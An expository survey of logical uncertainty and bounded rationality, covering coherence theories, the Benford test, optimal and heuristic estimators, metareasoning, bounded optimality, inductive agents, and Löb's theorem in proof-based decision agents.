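In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that coherence requires someone betting on a remote digit of π to compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Ian Hacking replied the same year with a more lenient theory. A person can know p, and know that p implies q, without knowing q, because they have never put the two together. Hacking therefore replaced logical possibility with personal possibility, under which a statement is possible for a person if they do not know it is false.

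This makes the robot's uncertainty legitimate, but it barely constrains someone who has worked out very little. A person who has never noticed that large primes are odd can bet on 2 without breaking any rule.

In 1983, Daniel Garber approached the problem through an example from the history of science. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, and in 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the difference. Physicists took this as strong support for the theory. But if E is the old observation and H the new theory, P(E) was already 1, so P(H given E) = P(H) and the observation gives H no support.

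Garber answered that Einstein had instead learned that H entails E. He added a new basic sentence to the language for each claim of the form "A entails B" and allowed it to have any probability. The main constraint is that anyone certain of both A and "A entails B" must also be certain of B. Discovering an entailment can then raise the probability of a theory. Mercier and colleagues suggest a very similar constraint as a way forward.

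Garber's reasoner is still omniscient about the logic of "and", "or" and "not", and every known method for checking formulas of that kind can take time exponential in their length. The constraint also specifies what a reasoner should do after learning that A entails B, but not how likely the entailment is beforehand.

In 2004 Haim Gaifman tied probabilities to a limited amount of deduction. The reasoner works with a finite stock of sentences, and its probabilities only have to respect deductions that stay within that stock. A theorem can have a probability below 1 if every proof of it uses sentences outside the stock. For example, the robot's stock could include the fact that large primes are not divisible by 2 or 5, but not the long calculation of the trillionth prime. Giving 1/4 to each of the four remaining last digits is then coherent relative to the stock, but so is giving 97% to the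 digit 3 and 1% to each of the others.

### Coherence in the limit

Another response requires full coherence only in the limit. A program outputs a probability M_n(φ) for the sentence φ at each stage n. As n grows, these values converge to P(φ), where P is coherent.

Abram Demski described such a program in 2012. The process starts with the axioms and draws sentences at random, with short ones more likely. It keeps each sentence that is consistent with everything already kept and discards the rest. If this continues forever, it produces a theory that settles every sentence, and P(φ) is the chance that φ ends up in that theory. No program can carry out the consistency check, but one can approximate it at stage n by looking for contradictions with proofs of up to n symbols. Paul Christiano proposed a faster algorithm in 2014 that also imposes more of the laws of probability as its computing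 time grows.

In 2013 Hutter and three colleagues studied which distributions can learn general laws from instances. One property they considered, Gaifman's condition, requires the probability of "every number has property F" to be the limit, as n grows, of the probability of "the numbers from 0 to n all have F". This condition is far too strong for arithmetic.

If Goldbach's conjecture is true, then for each n it is provable that all even numbers from 4 to n are sums of two primes. Each of these finite statements therefore has probability 1, and the conjecture must have probability 1 as well. If the conjecture is false, a counterexample refutes it and it gets probability 0. Mercier and colleagues show that the same holds for every sentence of arithmetic, so P would have to match the truth exactly. No formula of arithmetic can define such a P, so no program can converge to it.

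They show that without Gaifman's condition, programs can converge to a coherent distribution over arithmetic. But at any given stage, we have no guarantee that the current value is close to the limit, and we may not even know whether it is too high or too low. If we could compute how long to wait for an error below 1/4, we could compute P well enough to build R. A program that gave only rising lower bounds would be just as impossible, because a lower bound on P(not φ) gives an upper bound on P(φ), and with both bounds we could compute P. Statisticians also rely on results about the limit, but they usually know roughly how fast their errors shrink as samples grow.

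Convergence for each statement therefore doesn't constrain today's probability, as with the program that displays "2" for a million years before the right digit. A program can give arbitrary probabilities to a claim about a computation until the computation finishes, and then switch to 1 or 0. Garrabrant and colleagues criticize Demski's approach for this.

Even approaching the limit as fast as possible may be the wrong aim. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, consider a statement from a class in which 25% of the statements have been true. For an agent with no time to work out whether the statement is true, 0.25 seems the right probability. But if the statement is provable or refutable, the limit is 1 or 0, which gives no reason to assign 0.25 in the meantime.

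### Inductive coherence

Garrabrant and colleagues propose a stricter standard, inductive coherence, for M_n(φ_n), the probability that the nth sentence on a list gets at stage n. It covers every list for which a program can produce φ_n in time polynomial in n. Given three such lists φ_n, ψ_n and χ_n, if one can prove for each n that exactly one of the three sentences is true, then M_n(φ_n) + M_n(ψ_n) + M_n(χ_n) must approach 1. The probability of a contradiction must also approach 0, and M_n(φ_n) must converge if each sentence on the list provably implies the next.

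So if every sentence on such a list is a theorem, M_n(φ_n) approaches 1, even if the proofs become far too long to find by stage n. The standard also implies coherence in the limit, because a list may repeat the same sentence forever.

In the robot's case, let the nth question be about the last digit of the 10^n-th prime, so that the trillionth prime comes up at n = 12. The probability that the digit is even must approach 0, and the total probability of 1, 3, 7 and 9 must approach 1. But the definition covers only logical relations between sentences, not frequencies, so it gives no reason to split the probability evenly among those four digits. It also doesn't limit how long a single stage may take. The paper includes an algorithm that meets the standard, a variant of Demski's that draws random programs that print whole lists of sentences.

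### The Benford test

The Benford test, introduced in 2015 in an earlier version of the paper by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, concerns frequencies. Under Benford's law, the leading digit in many collections of numbers is d with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d). That is 30.1% for a leading 1, 17.6% for a 2 and 4.6% for a 9.

Powers of 3 follow this law. The first twenty, from 3 to 3,486,784,401, have the leading digits

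3, 9, 2, 8, 2, 7, 2, 6, 1, 5, 1, 5, 1, 4, 1, 4, 1, 3, 1, 3.

Six of the twenty, or 30%, are 1s. The number 3^k starts with a 1 when the fractional part of k·log₁₀ 3 is below log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.30103. Since log₁₀ 3 is irrational, these fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 30.1% of them fall below that value.

The test uses powers of 3 that grow much faster. Write 3↑k for 3^k, and let each further arrow stand for repeating the previous operation. The sequence 3↑3, 3↑↑3, 3↑↑↑3 and so on begins as follows:

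| Term | Value | Leading digit |
|---|---|---|
| 3↑3 | 27 | 2 |
| 3↑↑3 | 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987 | 7 |
| 3↑↑↑3 | a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes | unknown |

The Benford test uses the sequence 3↑ⁿ3, where ↑ⁿ stands for n of Knuth's up-arrows. Probably no one will ever know the first digit of the third term, 3↑↑↑3. The best available estimate of the probability that this digit is a 1 is 0.30103, the figure for a typical power of 3. A program passes the test if it runs within a given time limit and its probabilities for "the first digit of the nth term is a 1" approach log₁₀ 2 as n grows.

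A program that prints 0.30103 in answer to everything also passes. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore generalise the test to every set of sentences whose truth looks like a series of tosses of a biased coin. They call a set of provable and refutable sentences an irreducible pattern with probability p if no quick program can pick out a subset in which the share of provable sentences differs much from p. More exactly, let W be a program of K(W) bits that selects sentences from the set within the time limit, and let r be the share of provable sentences among the first m it selects. For some constant c, every such W and every m ≥ 3 must satisfy

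|r − p| < c·K(W)·√(log log m) / √m.

The right-hand side shrinks just slowly enough that real coin tosses stay within it. The bound is looser for longer programs because there are more of them, and some would fit the data by luck.

A program passes the generalised test if its probabilities approach p on every irreducible pattern. The paper's algorithm does this by searching for a reference class. For each candidate value of p, it searches for a short program that picks out a set containing the sentence in question, and checks whether the share of provable sentences among those already settled in the set is close to p. It then uses other programs to search for subsets that also contain the sentence. A subset with a clearly different share counts against the candidate. The algorithm outputs the candidate that does best on these checks.

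This would give the right answer on the arrow sequence if its leading digits follow Benford's law and form an irreducible pattern, though nobody has proved either. The guarantee again holds only in the limit. The time allowed is also extremely long, growing at least as fast as N⁵, where N is the sentence's position in a list of all sentences. For a sentence of a hundred characters, N could be around 2^800, which allows more than 10^1200 steps, enough for the robot to compute the trillionth prime outright.

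The algorithm ignores the logical relations between sentences, so its probabilities need not become coherent even in the limit. Inductive coherence accounts for those relations but does not guarantee what the algorithm does. The criterion in *Logical Induction* covers both, because a trader could profit from either kind of mistake. If exactly one of three statements is true and their probabilities keep adding up to 1.1, a trader who sells a bet on each gains 0.1 every time. If a quarter of the statements in a patternless list are true and each gets probability 0.4, a trader who sells bets on them gains 0.15 on average.

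### Optimal estimators

Scoring answers by their average error avoids formal theories altogether. *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) begins with a bet on the number on a passing car's licence plate, 7614829. A friend who is bad at mental arithmetic offers you odds of 10 to 1 that the number is composite. You should accept if the probability that it is prime is above 1/11, or about 9%.

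The prime number theorem gives a probability of about 1/ln 7,614,829, or 6.3%, that a number of this size is prime. The number is odd, which doubles the probability, and it isn't divisible by 3 or 5, which multiplies it by 3/2 and then by 5/4. The result is about 24% (Kosoy rounds earlier and gets 22%), so you take the bet. You lose it because the number is 271 × 28,099.

24% is still a reasonable estimate, because about 24% of numbers of this size that pass the same three checks are prime. Suppose we score each answer by its squared distance from the truth, counting prime as 1 and composite as 0, so that lower scores are better. Always answering 0.24 gives an average score of 0.24 × 0.76² + 0.76 × 0.24² ≈ 0.18. Always answering 0 scores 0.24, and always answering 0.5 scores 0.25. In general, if a share p of the statements are true, the best constant answer is p.

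Kosoy's definition applies this to all fast programs. Take a set L, such as the primes, and for each size k a probability distribution over questions of the form "is x in L?" An estimator P that runs in polynomial time is optimal if, for every other polynomial-time estimator Q,

E[(P(x) − L(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − L(x))²] + ε(k).

Here E is the average over the distribution, L(x) is 1 if x is in L and 0 otherwise, and ε(k) eventually becomes smaller than 1 divided by any polynomial in k. Kosoy also considers a version in which no fast program can produce numbers that correlate with the estimator's errors.

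Optimal estimators behave much like ordinary probabilities. Under suitable conditions, about 70% of the questions given an estimate near 0.7 have the answer "yes". Adding the estimates for two sets with no members in common gives an estimate for their union, and multiplying the estimates for suitably independent questions gives an estimate of the probability that all the answers are "yes".

Primality is a poor example for this definition. Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena found a polynomial-time test for primes in 2002, so for large enough k an optimal estimator makes almost no errors. Cryptography offers better examples. If some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, then there are yes-or-no questions about their hidden inputs that no fast program can answer noticeably better than a coin toss, so answering 1/2 every time is optimal.

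Proving that a particular estimator is optimal is usually hard, because one must show that no fast program does better. Kosoy instead shows that optimal estimators exist, using a weaker definition of a small error. One exists for every problem if the estimator may use a short piece of advice for each question size, but this result is rather trivial because the advice can be the best program itself. A more useful result applies when one can quickly generate random questions together with roughly correct answers. The estimator generates a batch of these, runs every program up to a certain length on them, and uses the one with the lowest squared error on the real question. This is in effect a Levin search with the proof checker replaced by a score on practice questions.

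Whether a probability is good depends on the distribution of questions. If the friend had chosen the licence plate from a list of products of two primes, the right probability would be 0 instead of 24%. The definition doesn't say which distribution a single question comes from, and it allows large errors on rare questions. Kosoy also avoids statements such as "there are no odd perfect numbers", where nobody knows whether a bet could be settled or how long that would take.

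### Heuristic estimators

Mathematicians often estimate a single quantity from an argument about its structure, without using a distribution of similar questions. They start by assuming independence and correct the estimate when they find a reason to. For example, they can estimate how many twin primes there are, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A number near n is prime with probability about 1/ln n, so if n and n + 2 were independent, both would be prime with probability about 1/(ln n)². Summing these probabilities gives about 6,250 pairs below a million.

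But n and n + 2 are not independent. Both are odd with probability 1/2, rather than the 1/4 that independence would give, so the estimate should double to about 12,500. The probability that neither is divisible by 3 is 1/3, rather than 4/9, which lowers the estimate to about 9,370. The same correction for 5 gives about 8,780, and correcting for all primes gives about 8,250. The true number is 8,169.

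*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) asks whether a program could reason in this way. Such a program, a heuristic estimator, would take a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments and return a best guess. The arguments don't have to be proofs. The method also differs from sampling, which would estimate the number of twin primes by checking random numbers.

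They suggest Boolean circuits as a simple place to start. A circuit combines input bits through "and", "or" and "not" gates, and the goal is to estimate the share of inputs for which it outputs 1. Computing this share exactly can require trying every input. If each of the two wires entering an "and" gate carries a 1 half the time, the presumption of independence gives an estimate of 1/4 for how often the gate outputs 1. An argument that both wires always carry the same bit should raise the estimate to 1/2, and an argument that they always carry opposite bits should lower it to 0.

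Christiano and colleagues list coherence properties that such an estimator should have, and find no existing candidate that satisfies them. Later work on circuits focused on linearity and respect for proofs. An estimator is linear if its estimate for X + Y is the sum of its estimates for X and Y. It respects proofs if, when given a proof that X is at least 0, it does not return a negative estimate for X.

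*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If G(Y | π) is the estimate of a quantity Y given an argument π, the simplest form of this is

G(Y − G(Y | π) | π) = 0.

For example, suppose an estimator has only the argument about odd numbers and estimates that there are 12,500 twin primes. If the same argument leads it to estimate that this is 4,000 too high, it should have returned 8,500. This resembles Kosoy's condition that no fast program can find a correlation with the errors, but here the estimator estimates its own error on a single quantity.

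The main open problem in the 2022 paper is to find an estimator that accepts good uses of the presumption of independence without also accepting spurious arguments. A partial argument can easily mislead. In the twin primes example, the point about odd numbers is correct, but on its own it moves the estimate from about 1,900 too low to about 4,300 too high, and someone who wanted a high answer could stop there. A heuristic estimator would determine what to conclude from the arguments it has, but not which arguments to look for before the deadline.

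## Choosing an action before the answer is known

As *Logical uncertainty, kind of. A proposal, at least* points out, the robot only wants the cookie and needs no preference about the last digit of the trillionth prime. Once it has a probability for each digit, it should guess one with the highest probability, because a guess of 7, for example, wins with whatever probability the robot gives to 7. If it gives 1/4 each to 1, 3, 7 and 9, any of the four will do.

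But the robot has to make another decision first, which is whether to guess now or go on calculating.

### Counting the cost of thinking

In 1968 the statistician I. J. Good suggested that a chess program should choose which lines of play to examine by how much examining each one was likely to improve its move. In 1971 he named the general idea type II rationality, "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs", to distinguish it from type I rationality, the ordinary maximisation of expected utility. James Matheson had arrived at the same idea independently, drawing on Ronald Howard's theory of the value of information, which measures how much better one can expect to choose after learning something. The result of a calculation can have value in the same way, even though it follows from what one already knows.

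A theorem enumerator does not account for the time it takes. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, call a program calculatively rational if it eventually returns what would have been the right choice when it started. A chess program can meet this standard even if it takes 10^50 times too long to choose each move. Russell and Subramanian therefore distinguish computable behaviour, which some program eventually produces, from feasible behaviour, which some program produces on time on a particular machine.

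One remedy is to use algorithms that give a usable result whenever someone stops them. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy named these "anytime algorithms" in 1988. Selection sort, which repeatedly moves the smallest remaining item to the end of the sorted part of the list, is an example. If someone stops it halfway, the smallest half of the items are already in order, which may be all the user needs.

Most methods of proof search give no partial result, but *Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth* (Horvitz and Klein, 1995) describes one that does. To test whether a conclusion follows from some premises, the prover looks for a counterexample, a case where the premises are true and the conclusion is false. It works in propositional logic, where the number of combinations of truth values to check is known in advance, so it can track the share it has ruled out. The larger that share grows without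 a counterexample, the more likely it is that the conclusion follows.

Let p be the probability at the start that the conclusion follows, and let r be the chance of getting this far without a counterexample when one exists. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

p / (p + r(1 − p)).

Horvitz and Klein ran the prover on 750 random problems, and the conclusion followed in 30% of them. In the others, the search had a 20% chance of covering two-fifths of the combinations without finding a counterexample. When a search gets that far without finding one, the probability that the conclusion follows is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 0.68. Sorting the parts of each problem beforehand made counterexamples turn up sooner, which cut the 20% to 8% and raised the probability to 0.84.

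The difference can change what an agent should do. Suppose that acting on the conclusion gains 1 if it follows and loses 3 if it doesn't, while doing nothing gains 0. Acting has a positive expected value only if the probability that the conclusion follows is above 3/4. After two-fifths of the search, an agent should therefore act if it is using the sorted version but not if it is using the unsorted one.

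Each of these problems had only four basic statements, so a truth table with 16 rows would have settled it. The method is also hard to extend to ZFC, whose language is first-order logic. The search space there has no known size and can grow during the search, so checking 10^20 strings does not complete any known fraction of it. Horvitz and Klein suggest estimating the size from features of the problem, which would add another uncertain quantity.

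### What six more seconds are worth

Russell and Wefald (1991), in *Principles of metareasoning*, developed the approach now known as rational metareasoning, in which an agent reasons about how to reason. Its central quantity is the value of computation. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes this as the expected improvement in the agent's decision from running a computation and then continuing in the best possible way, minus a penalty for all the computing involved. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop computing and take the action that looks best.

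Now change the robot's game so that calculation has a chance. The robot has a program that takes six seconds, and it believes that the program will find the digit in that time with probability 0.7. If the program fails, the robot still has time to guess, with a 1/4 chance of being right. Its chance of winning is then

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.775.

Guessing at once wins with probability 0.25, so running the program gains an expected 0.525 of a cookie. In the original game, the robot loses nothing by using time before the deadline, so it should run the program. If it has another use for the six seconds, it should run the program only if that use is worth less than 0.525 of a cookie.

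If the robot loses a fixed amount c for each second it thinks, there is also a limit on how long it should think on average. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) proves that the expected number of steps under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by the loss per step. Knowing the digit would raise the robot's chance from 0.25 to 1, so the bound is 0.75/c. At 0.05 cookies a second, the robot should think for no more than 15 seconds on average.

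This limits the average but not every case. Hay and his co-authors describe a choice between an option that succeeds half the time and one whose success rate is equally likely to be one-third or two-thirds. Each simulation of the second option subtracts a small amount from the agent's utility. Whenever successes and failures are equal in number, the agent's beliefs are the same as at the start, so another simulation is worth exactly as much as the first. Knowing the true rate would add only 1/12 to the agent's expected utility, but an agent following the best policy will occasionally lose more than that by running simulations.

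### Where the 0.7 comes from

The 0.7 in the robot's calculation is a judgement under logical uncertainty. The program and its input already determine whether it will finish within six seconds. The robot could find out by running it, but that would take the six seconds it is deciding whether to spend. It could also try the program on smaller primes and extrapolate, which takes time too. To decide whether that trial is worth the time, the robot needs to estimate how much it would help, and it can then ask whether making that estimate is worth the time. Horvitz et al. (1989) observe in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* that an agent with limited resources is inevitably uncertain about the value of its future reasoning.

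This could lead to an infinite regress. Russell and Subramanian point out that even the first step, choosing the best computation, is often harder than the original problem. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) showed that even simple versions of the task are computationally hard.

The regress matters less when the decision doesn't depend on an exact estimate. If the program finishes with probability q, running it gains 0.75q cookies on average, before subtracting what the robot loses by spending six seconds on it. Suppose that loss is 0.3 cookies. The robot should then run the program if q is above 0.4. If it is confident that q lies between 0.6 and 0.8, it gains nothing by refining the estimate, because the decision would stay the same. A mistake near the threshold also does little harm. If q is really 0.35 and the robot runs the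 program anyway, it loses less than 0.04 cookies on average. This assumes that the robot's range for q is about right, and it may have no proof of that either.

The robot could also stop deliberating at some level and follow a fixed rule, such as "run the program whenever at least seven seconds remain", without asking whether applying the rule is worth the time. This ends the regress, but the rule may be a bad one.

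A short-sighted, or myopic, estimate is more flexible. The agent pretends that it can run at most one more computation before acting and asks whether that computation is worth running. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that finding the best sequence of computations is intractable, but that planners using myopic estimates have done better than planners with no metareasoning.

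A robot that relies on myopic estimates can stop computing too early. If its program is divided into six one-second steps and only the last can produce a digit, the first step on its own never improves the guess. A myopic robot would therefore not run it, and would miss out on the 0.525. Hay and colleagues prove that the myopic rule never makes the opposite error of computing for too long, because the best policy also continues whenever the myopic rule does.

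The rule also gives an upper limit on how long the best policy can run. For example, an agent might have to choose between an option with a known chance of success and one whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If a success is worth 1 and each simulation subtracts c from the agent's payoff, the best policy stops after at most 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, which is 22 when c is 0.01.

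### Why a theorem prover has to choose too

The plain enumerator searches for proofs in an order its programmer fixed in advance. That order is itself a policy for choosing what to search next, and a very poor one. Anyone who wants a proof sooner has to decide which part of the search to try next, and the best order depends on where the proof is.

Limited memory forces similar decisions. A prover that stores the lines it derives can reuse them. At 100 bytes a line, a terabyte holds 10^10 lines, and a prover deriving a million lines a second would fill it in under three hours. After that, it has to discard an old line for every new one it keeps, before anyone knows which lines the proof will need.

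Suppose a prover last saved its work 100 days ago, saving takes an hour, and the machine has a 1% chance of failing on any day. The prover can't derive that failure rate from ZFC alone. Waiting until tomorrow to save would lose one day's work on average, so it is better to save now if the work is worth keeping, which depends on whether it will lead to a proof.

### The best program for a given machine

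Russell and Subramanian object that type II rationality repeats the original mistake one level up. It asks for the best deliberation before each decision, although finding that deliberation takes computing time too. Their alternative, bounded optimality, is a standard for programs. For a machine M and a set E of environments with given probabilities, a bounded-optimal program is

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E),

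where l ranges over all the programs that M can run and V is the average utility that M achieves when running l. Any time a program spends on thinking about its own thinking already counts in V.

A bounded agent can be judged against the best program its hardware can run. In tournament chess on a computer with 8 megabytes of memory, a program that searched every game to its end would find the best move but lose on time. The memory has 2^26 bits, so it can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, or about 10^(20 million). Only some of them play legal chess, and at least one of those has the best average result against grandmasters. That program meets the standard, even if nobody can identify it.

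For simpler machines, it is possible to say which program is best. These agents have a stock of decision procedures, each with a running time and an average quality. If the deadline is known, the best program is the single procedure with the highest quality among those that finish in time. If each second of running time instead reduces the value of the result by a fixed amount c, the best program is the procedure with the highest quality minus c times its running time.

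When the deadline is uncertain, it is useful to run several procedures in sequence. Suppose the robot's game is equally likely to end at any moment in the first ten seconds, without notice, and the robot then gives the best answer it has. If it only runs the six-second program, it has an answer in 40% of games and wins 0.4 × 0.775 = 31% of all games. If it picks a digit first, which takes almost no time, and then runs the program, it also wins a quarter of the other 60%, for a total of 46%.

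Russell and Subramanian simulated a mail-sorting machine that had to read each postcode before the next letter arrived. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of neural networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware.

They also construct a program that needs no information about when the deadline will come. It runs the best program for a time budget of 1 second, then the best for 2, 4, 8 and so on. If the deadline comes after t seconds, the first budget in this series that is at least t is less than 2t, and the budgets up to and including it add up to less than 4t. On a machine four times as fast, the program therefore does at least as well as the best program for t seconds does on the original machine.

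Bounded optimality is useless when applied to a single question. If E contains only the game about the trillionth prime, the best program prints the correct digit immediately, and the designer would have to know the digit to write that program. The standard becomes useful when E contains more questions than a program could store answers to. Even then, the designer has to estimate V without working out every case, so the designer faces the logical uncertainty instead of the robot. But the designer is in a better position to handle it, with months to make a choice that the robot will use thousands of times.

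### Learning which advice to trust

An agent can also learn from experience which computations are worth running. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, set out what an agent facing an endless series of decisions should learn in the long run. They don't try to specify the best use of ten hours on a particular computer or the right odds on Goldbach's conjecture, and they argue that no theory could do so for every problem.

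In each round, the agent chooses one of several options and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also gives an estimate of that reward. Advice comes from a set of hypotheses, usually all programs that run within some time limit. In each round, every hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The theory makes two demands:

1. The agent's estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run.
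2. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation in some rounds. In these tests, the rewards must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

An agent that meets both demands is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA. Under the second demand, the agent may ignore a hypothesis that promises too much, but only after that hypothesis has done badly enough in tests.

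The main example is a bet on π. In round t, the agent can take either a sure payment x_t or the 2^t-th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Assume that the agent cannot predict these digits better than a coin toss. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises x_t. The payment always equals the promise, so no test can count against this hypothesis, and from some round on the agent's estimate must be at least x_t. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. The digit pays 0.5 on average, so from some round on the estimate must also be at least 0.49. The same holds for 0.499 and every other promise below 1/2.

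So in the long run, the agent must estimate that it will earn at least the larger of 1/2 and x_t. Since it may not overestimate, it must earn that much on average. It can do so only by betting on the digit when x_t is below 1/2 and taking the payment when x_t is above 1/2, in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

The same process could correct the robot's 0.7. Suppose the robot plays a long series of prime-guessing games and tests a hypothesis that recommends running the six-second program and predicts a reward of 0.77 cookies. If the program finishes 70% of the time, the prediction holds up. If it finishes only half the time, the robot wins 62.5% of the tests, and its reward falls short of the prediction by 0.145 cookies on average. After enough tests, the robot has good reason to reject the hypothesis.

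The promises prevent unfair comparisons. Suppose the options are sums of money and one policy always takes the largest. If an agent tests this policy only when every sum is small, and tests a worse policy when the sums are large, the worse policy could earn more. If the first policy promises exactly the largest sum on offer, it keeps its promise whichever rounds the agent tests it in.

### What the theorems guarantee

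Oesterheld and colleagues construct a BRIA by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it predicts, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation, and that bidder pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that predicts too much loses money until it can no longer win. All hypotheses also receive a small allowance, so that even one that has lost everything eventually gets another test. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, which keeps the agent from overestimating in the long run.

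This agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, but it does need more except in trivial cases. If the agent ran within their time limit, one of the hypotheses could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different one and predict a reward of 1. The agent would never test that hypothesis, which would violate the second demand.

Two theorems give lower bounds on the agent's long-run average reward. If a fast program can find an option with a guaranteed reward in every round, the agent's average is at least the average of those guarantees. This also protects the agent from schemes that extract money from it round after round. The second theorem covers options whose payoffs are fixed but look random, such as those determined by distant digits of π. If the agent cannot pick out rounds in which these payoffs differ on average from their expected values, its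 average reward is at least the average of those expected values.

These guarantees hold only in the limit. An agent could take the worst option for the first million rounds and still be a BRIA. The wait can also be very long. In the paper's example of an allowance, the i-th hypothesis receives 1/(n·i²) in round n, so the tenth would need about 3 × 10^21 rounds before its allowance alone let it bid 0.5. An allowance of 1/(√n·i²) also meets the conditions and cuts this to about 660 rounds, but it permits more overestimation along the way. If the hypotheses are programs listed in order of length, a 100-bit program is around number 2^100 on the list, and even with the larger allowance it would need about 10^119 rounds.

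The theory is also myopic, considering only the reward from the present decision. It assumes that another round always follows, so the agent can lose at most one round's reward on a test. A robot that might break itself by following bad advice would need further protection.

The theory also does not require the agent's estimates to obey the laws of probability across related statements. It was partly inspired by logical inductors, which assign probabilities to statements so that no efficient trader can exploit them without limit. Oesterheld and his co-authors leave open whether a modified BRIA could have similar coherence properties.

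Their last main theorem concerns two BRIAs that play the same game against each other repeatedly. In the long run, each must earn at least what it could guarantee itself with a single fixed move. For any pattern of joint play that gives both players more than this minimum, some pair of BRIAs converges to a pattern as close to it as one likes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Two BRIAs can therefore learn to cooperate almost all the time in this game, but the theorem doesn't imply that any given pair will.

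## When the agent's own choice decides the answer

An agent controls which answer is correct when the question depends on its own behaviour, as with the machine asked whether it will print a 7. Let A be a program that chooses an action, and let U be a larger program that runs A and prints a payoff. U takes no input and uses no randomness, so its payoff is a fixed number, like a digit of π, but A's choice determines which number. The LessWrong wiki page on *ambient decision theory*, one approach to such problems, describes this as controlling which mathematical structure a definition refers to.

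What an agent does when it finds a proof about its own action affects whether that proof exists, so enumerating theorems is not enough to give the agent its answer. Suppose A searches for a proof that it will take action 1. If A takes action 2 whenever it finds one, it will never find one in a consistent theory, because the record of its run would then prove that it takes action 2. If A instead takes action 1 whenever it finds one, and searches for long enough, Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists and that A takes action 1.

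### Löb's theorem

Write PA for Peano arithmetic and □P for the statement "P has a proof in PA". PA can express this statement because one can encode proofs as numbers. Martin Löb proved the following in 1955:

If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves □P → P only for sentences P that it also proves. This may seem surprising, since □P → P means only that if PA proves P, then P is true. For example, PA can prove "if Goldbach's conjecture has a proof in PA, then it is true" only if it can prove the conjecture itself. The theorem also holds for ZFC, with □P meaning that ZFC proves P.

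Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, points out that Gödel's theorem about consistency is a special case. If P is "0 = 1", then □P → P amounts to the claim that PA is consistent, so if PA proves its own consistency, it also proves that 0 = 1. (Löb's theorem also makes it hard for an agent to approve a successor that relies on proofs in the agent's own theory.)

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists what the proof needs, which is a self-referential sentence and three facts about provability:

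- If PA proves X, then PA proves □X.
- PA proves that if □(X → Y) and □X, then □Y.
- PA proves □X → □□X.

The self-referential sentence L is "if L has a proof, then P", or □L → P. Now suppose PA proves □P → P. The argument goes as follows:

1. By the definition of L, PA proves L → (□L → P).
2. By the first two facts, PA proves □L → (□□L → □P).
3. By the third fact, □L already gives □□L, so PA proves □L → □P.
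4. Combining this with □P → P, PA proves □L → P.
5. But □L → P is L itself, so PA has proved L, and by the first fact it proves □L.
6. From □L and step 4, PA proves P.

Löb's theorem can produce good outcomes. Levine describes a program called FairBot, which plays the Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other. Let P be "both FairBots cooperate". If P has a proof, each program finds the proof it needs and cooperates, which makes P true. PA can prove this implication, □P → P, from the source code. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves P, and both programs cooperate. This result comes from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Barász, Christiano and colleagues.

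The same reasoning can also lead to disaster. The forum post *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* describes a choice between drinking coffee, worth 1, and a fatal option, worth −100. The agent follows the rule "if I can prove that I will take the fatal option, take it, and otherwise drink coffee". A proof that it takes the fatal option would make it do so. Such a proof therefore exists, and the agent takes the fatal option.

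### An agent that searches for proofs

*What a reduction of "could" could look like*, a 2010 forum post by cousin_it, describes an agent, A, that chooses by proving theorems. A has its own source code and that of U, the program that determines its payoff. It searches all proofs up to some maximum length and lists every theorem of the form "if A takes action a, then U returns payoff u". It then takes the action with the highest payoff on the list.

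The post applies this to Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a box only if it predicts that the agent will take that box alone and leave a second box containing $1,000. The predictor runs A to make its prediction. Two short theorems follow from the code of U: taking one box pays $1,000,000, and taking both pays $1,000. The agent therefore takes one box.

The agent takes only one action, so most of the theorems on its list start from a false assumption, and in logic a false assumption implies anything. Suppose PA proved that the agent won't take both boxes. It would then also prove "if A takes both boxes, then U pays $1,000,000,000". If the agent found this theorem, it would take both boxes, and PA would have proved something false. So if PA proves only truths, the agent never finds such a theorem.

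### Five dollars or ten

That argument works because the agent compares everything it has proved and takes the highest payoff. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill, and the payoff is the amount it takes. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give an agent that gets this wrong. It searches for some time for a proof of a sentence of the form

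"if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y",

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

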